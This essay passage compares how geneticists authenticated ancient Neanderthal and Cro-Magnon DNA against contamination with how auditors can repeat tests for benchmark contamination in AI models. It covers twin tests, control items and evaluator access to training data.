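The researchers first measured the amino acids in 64 fossils and kept the nine that were well enough preserved, four Neanderthals and five early modern humans. All four Neanderthals yielded Neanderthal-type DNA in two independent extracts, and none of the modern humans did. If four positive results had fallen at random among the nine fossils, the chance of their matching the four Neanderthals would have been 1 in 126. Contamination from a curator can't explain the pattern, because living people don't have Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA.

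Serre and colleagues describe no repeat in a second laboratory, so their work is also an example of good evidence that doesn't meet the sixth criterion. Its weakness was statistical power. They calculated that DNA from five early modern humans and from living people could exclude a Neanderthal contribution above 25 per cent. Excluding 10 per cent would take about 50 fossils, and excluding 5 per cent would take more than anyone had found. They noted that a smaller contribution remained possible, and later research found one.

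### Typing everyone who touched the bone

The method of Serre and colleagues can't authenticate the DNA of an early modern human, because that DNA is expected to look like a living person's. If geneticists reject every such sequence as possible contamination, they will also reject all the genuine ones. Caramelli, Milani and colleagues (2008), in *A 28,000 Years Old Cro-Magnon mtDNA Sequence*, tried to solve this problem by identifying the people whose DNA could have contaminated the sample.

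Researchers used bones from Paglicci Cave in southern Italy that only seven people had touched between the excavation in 2003 and the DNA analysis. They sequenced the same mitochondrial region in all seven, and none of their sequences matched the bone's. A laboratory in Barcelona repeated part of the analysis on a piece of the shin bone and got the same sequence as the main laboratory in Florence.

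At one position, 27 of 56 copies had a T where the others had a C, which might have meant that a second person's DNA was present. Caramelli and colleagues treated another extract with the enzyme that removes decayed cytosines, and the T disappeared, so it probably came from damage.

They conclude that the sequence "cannot possibly" be contamination, which is too strong. The seven people are only the known handlers. Gilbert and Willerslev mention human DNA in commonly used reaction tubes, and the sequence from the bone is common in Europe, so it could have come from someone else. Still, the record of handlers excludes the contaminants already on the bone, which a second laboratory is worst at detecting, and the Barcelona result makes contamination in Florence less likely. Together, the two checks are more useful than two more extracts would be, because they guard against different errors.

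### Two teams and one Neanderthal bone

The most instructive dispute began in 2006, when two teams published nuclear DNA sequences from the same Neanderthal bone. One team was at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig, and the other worked with the Joint Genome Institute in California. The bone came from Vindija Cave in Croatia and is about 38,000 years old by radiocarbon dating. Serre and colleagues had already tested it with a PCR that copies both Neanderthal and modern human DNA. Of the 85 copies, 73 were of the Neanderthal type, an unusually high share. Another bone from the cave yielded only 4 of 89.

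The teams used different sequencing methods and different statistics, so their disagreement might have come from the analysis. Both teams had published their sequences, so Wall and Kim could rule this out by running one analysis on both datasets. The Leipzig team had not published its final filtered set, so Wall and Kim rebuilt the filters and came within 0.2 per cent of the original number of matching bases. The table gives their results, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

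| | California data | Leipzig data |
|---|---|---|
| Bases analysed | 36,490 | 750,694 |
| Average age of the common ancestor of a human and a Neanderthal sequence | 706,000 years (466,000–1,028,000) | 560,000 years (509,000–615,000) |
| Time since the two populations separated | 325,000 years (135,000–557,000) | 35,000 years (33,000–51,000) |
| Neanderthal share of modern European ancestry | 0% (0–39) | 94% (81–100) |

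The last two rows can't both be right for one bone. The best estimate from the Leipzig data places the separation of Neanderthals from modern Europeans after the death of this Neanderthal. Fossils suggest that Neanderthals were a distinct group at least 250,000 years ago.

Wall and Kim then looked for a cause in the Leipzig data. They sorted the fragments into three groups by length: up to 50 bases, 51 to 100, and over 100. Old DNA tends to be in short pieces, so modern contamination should be concentrated in the longest group. The short fragments gave a date for the common ancestor similar to that from the California data, while the long ones looked much more modern. Taken at face value, the long fragments would mean that the Neanderthal was more similar to a living person than two members of the Hausa people of West Africa are to each other. The California data showed no such difference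 between short and long fragments. Mistakes in aligning fragments to the genome were an unlikely explanation, since long fragments are easier to align.

This pattern supported their estimates that 73 or 78 per cent of the Leipzig data was modern. But a model with no contamination fitted almost as well, so much of their argument depended on the disagreement with the California data.

Wall and Kim also reported an observation that didn't fit heavy contamination. About 90 per cent of the changes found only in the Neanderthal sequence were thought to be damage, which modern DNA lacks. If three-quarters of the Leipzig reads had been modern, the number of such changes per base should have been roughly a third of that in the California data, but it was almost the same. Wall and Kim suggested that the Leipzig data might also contain more sequencing errors, which look like changes unique to the Neanderthal.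 In support, they found that the C-to-T and G-to-A changes typical of damage made up a smaller fraction of the Neanderthal-only changes in the Leipzig data than in the California data.

### The reply and the second sequencing

Members of the Leipzig team replied in 2009. They agreed that the 2006 data contained modern DNA, but they disputed the method of measuring it. They argued that fragment length and damage were unreliable guides to contamination, and that only positions where Neanderthals differ from all living people could give a dependable estimate. Geneticists knew few such positions in the nuclear genome then, so the team proposed relying for the time being on mitochondrial differences, reads from the Y chromosome and repeated sequencing of the same fossil.

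Their revised estimate of contamination was between 11 and 41 per cent (Gopalan, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data*). Wall and Kim were therefore right that the data were contaminated but probably wrong about how much. Even the top of the revised range lies below Wall and Kim's 95 per cent interval of 51 to 97, which allowed for chance but not for a poor reference value. The two-reference formula gives 41 per cent only if real Neanderthal DNA carried the newer variant at 30 per cent of the positions, not the 21.8 per cent Wall and Kim assumed. That is higher than they thought plausible for any Neanderthal, so the data probably had some other fault as well. The lower estimates fit the observation about damage better, because contamination of 11 per cent would reduce the changes unique to the Neanderthal by only about a tenth.

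By then the team had gone back to the bone. For *A Complete Neandertal Mitochondrial Genome Sequence Determined by High-Throughput Sequencing*, Green, Malaspinas and colleagues (2008) made three new extracts and attached a tag to every fragment before it left the clean room. They then counted contamination in two ways:

- At seven positions where the Neanderthal differed from all 1,865 human sequences in a database, 229 of 230 informative reads were of the Neanderthal type. The contaminated share was 0.4 per cent, with an interval of 0.01 to 2.4.
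- At 133 positions where at least 99 per cent of a worldwide panel of 311 people differed from the Neanderthal, 9 of 1,963 reads were modern. This gave 0.5 per cent, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.87.

The second count uses slightly less certain positions to include more than eight times as many reads, and its interval is much narrower. In the first count, Green and colleagues left out five other reads that had a T where the Neanderthal has a C, because damage probably caused the difference. They counted the one read that matched living people as modern, although it was short and had damage at both ends.

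Nuclear copies of mitochondrial DNA, which had misled the dinosaur researchers, caused a problem here too. A first search missed 721 mitochondrial reads because they resembled the human nuclear genome more closely than human mitochondrial DNA, and 522 of these matched a single nuclear copy on chromosome 1. Green and colleagues recovered the reads by searching again with the Neanderthal's mitochondrial genome as the reference.

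These figures are mitochondrial, and the 2006 data had also seemed clean on mitochondrial evidence. But the tags had blocked one route for modern DNA to enter, and the new extracts were nearly clean. Much of the earlier contamination may therefore have entered after the DNA left the clean room. Establishing this required new sequences from the same bone, so a third party could not have done it by reanalysing the 2006 sequences.

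In 2010, the Leipzig researchers published their draft nuclear genome, which came from three Vindija bones and had very little contamination. They found that people outside Africa have between 1 and 4 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. This reversed the consensus among geneticists, who had mostly concluded from mitochondrial DNA that Neanderthals left no lasting contribution. The finding was consistent with the California team's 2006 interval of 0 to 20 per cent, and with the results of Serre and colleagues, who could exclude only large contributions.

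Danielewski and colleagues list "rejecting improbable results" among the older ways of authenticating ancient DNA. That rule would have correctly rejected the 2006 data, which implied 94 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, but applied as strictly in 2010, it might have rejected the discovery too. Contamination in the 2010 data was low by several measures, and this was a much better reason to accept the result than its improbability was to reject it.

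Geneticists now focus mostly on estimating damage and contamination from the sequences themselves, and less on independent replication. Much of that change is reasonable, because a laboratory with millions of reads can test its result in ways that a laboratory with one PCR product could not. But the Iceman's first genome had a low mitochondrial contamination estimate, and only a second sequencing showed that its apparent Steppe ancestry was false. Similarly, for the Bouldnor Cliff wheat, new sediment would be more useful than another analysis of the same 152 reads.

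### DNA from objects

Davidson, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity for authentication of ancient DNA from archaeological artefacts*, call for researchers to authenticate DNA recovered from archaeological objects too. A bone comes from one person, so a second person's DNA in it is foreign. But a tool or an ornament may carry DNA from everyone who touched it, from ancient users to museum curators. Two human sequences on one object could therefore come from two ancient users, and even a single repeatable sequence could come from a curator.

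*Ancient DNA and biomarkers from artefacts*, a study of prehistoric adhesives, shows that the problem is real. It tested 30 samples for human DNA, including lumps of tar, glue from tool handles and glue from repairs, and identified ancient human DNA in 19 of them. But in five of the eight repair samples, the human DNA showed no sign of damage, so the study concluded that it was probably modern. If a second laboratory had only looked for human DNA in those five samples, it would very likely have found it.

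Damage alone can't rule out contamination in museum specimens. Danielewski and colleagues note that a specimen can pick up DNA from other exhibits of a similar age, and that this DNA has the same damage. A researcher would also need a record of what the specimen had been stored with, much as Caramelli and colleagues needed a record of who had touched the bones they studied.

### What counts as a repeat of an AI audit

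Running a detector again on the same model, with the same benchmark and control items, is like taking a second extract from the cave bear tooth. It can expose a programming mistake or a chance result. But if the control items differ from the benchmark in style, the second run will repeat the error this causes. In the study by Zarzecki and his colleagues, the same false alarms appeared in a small, a medium and a large model. This would have looked like strong confirmation to anyone who didn't know that the tests of all three models used the same faulty comparison.

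Repeating a test provides more evidence when the second test's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a benchmark was in a model's training data, and that a detector flags 60 per cent of exposed benchmarks and 15 per cent of clean ones. A positive result raises the probability of exposure to 63 per cent. If the detector's mistakes all come from its control items, a second run with the same items will repeat the first result, right or wrong, and the probability stays at 63 per cent. A positive result from a second method with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would raise it to 87 per cent. If both methods were negative, the probability would fall from 30 to 9 per cent.

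| Repeat | What it can correct | What it may miss | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, same controls | Programming mistakes and chance | Unsuitable controls or an unsuitable score | Anyone with the first auditor's access |
| Same detector, new controls | Controls that don't match the benchmark | A score that responds to something other than exposure | Anyone with the first auditor's access and suitable texts |
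| Newly written test items | A score inflated by exposure | Exposure that doesn't raise the score | Anyone who can question the model |
| A marker planted before publication | Doubts about style or difficulty | Copies that lost the marker | Usually the benchmark's makers |
| A search of the training data | Doubts about the statistical method | Translations and thorough paraphrases | The developer, or anyone if the data are public |

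For someone without access to the training data, the best way to repeat the result is usually a twin test, which uses newly written items. Its errors come mainly from differences in difficulty between the new and original items, and have little to do with membership scores. If a membership audit and a twin test both point to exposure, a single mistake is therefore unlikely to explain both results. If they disagree, both may still be correct, because a model can have seen a benchmark without gaining from it.

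An auditor who writes 1,000 new items should keep some of them unpublished for the next team. If the first auditor used 500 items and passed the other 500 privately to a second auditor, the first auditor's interval would widen by about 40 per cent, but the second auditor could repeat the test on questions the model hasn't seen. Ideally, the second team should also write some questions of its own, because the first team may have made all 1,000 slightly too hard.

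The cave bear also has a close equivalent, a model that cannot have seen the benchmark because its training ended before anyone wrote the questions. If a detector finds exposure in such a model, the finding must be false. The test based on question order failed this check on some MMLU files, which it flagged for models that had never seen them. An auditor with an older open model can run the check without help from the developer of the suspected model. A pass is less informative than a failure, because the older model may respond to the text differently from the suspected one.

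Wall and Kim's comparison of short and long fragments suggests another check, which needs no new data. The auditor divides the items into groups that should differ in exposure and estimates c for each. Suppose the estimate is 25 per cent for items published before training ended and 20 per cent for items written afterwards. The true c for the later items should be zero, so most of the 25 per cent is probably error too. Correcting it in the same way as the estimates for papers from before ChatGPT gives (0.25 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 6 per cent.

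Grouping the items by how many copies exist on the web is riskier. Exposure should rise with the number of copies, but widely copied items may also be shorter or more predictable, and either could change a membership score. The Leipzig team raised a similar objection to relying on fragment length. A trend of this kind is worth investigating further but is too unreliable for a precise estimate.

Other people can do such checks only if the first auditor publishes more than a p-value. They need the score for every item, the control items or a private way of getting them, the exact model version and the settings. Wall and Kim didn't have the final filtered dataset, but they could rebuild it from the published sequences. Nobody can recompute membership scores for a model that its developer has withdrawn. Fossils have a similar limit because each extraction destroys some bone. Serre and colleagues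 had only enough of one specimen for two extractions.

### Who can look at the training data

Anyone can repeat the result for a few models, such as OLMo 2 and Pythia. A second auditor can search the training data for benchmark items and compare the count with the first auditor's estimate. This is the closest thing to a full independent repeat, which is why so many studies of detectors use these models. The result is only weak evidence about a commercial model with a different training set.

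Outsiders can partly repeat a result when a model's weights are public but its training data is private. They can choose new controls and try a different score, but they can't count the exposed items. Until recently, if a developer searched the data and published a count, outsiders had to take it on trust.

That began to change in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

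Neither employee-like access nor an agreed scope guarantees that an evaluator may search the training data for benchmark items. An employee can have wide access to a company's models and documents without permission to query its main corpus. To repeat a contamination audit, evaluators would need explicit permission to search both the main corpus and the post-training data. They would also need to look for paraphrases and translations, because a search for identical strings would only repeat the developer's own search and miss the same items.

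A record of which datasets went into which model would help, as the list of seven handlers helped Caramelli and colleagues, but like that list it would cover only the sources that somebody wrote down. An evaluator can test the record by searching the corpus for passages that the model reproduces word for word. If the search misses several long, distinctive passages, the corpus or the record is probably incomplete, and a count of zero for a benchmark is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

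Such a repeat can be useful even with redactions. An evaluator could publish the number of exposed items in each benchmark, the rule for counting an item as exposed and the share of test passages that the search found, without revealing what else is in the corpus. Outside auditors could then compare the count with their own estimates of c. If the developer allows it, a private list of the exposed items would be even more useful, because auditors could use it to measure how well their detectors work on that model.
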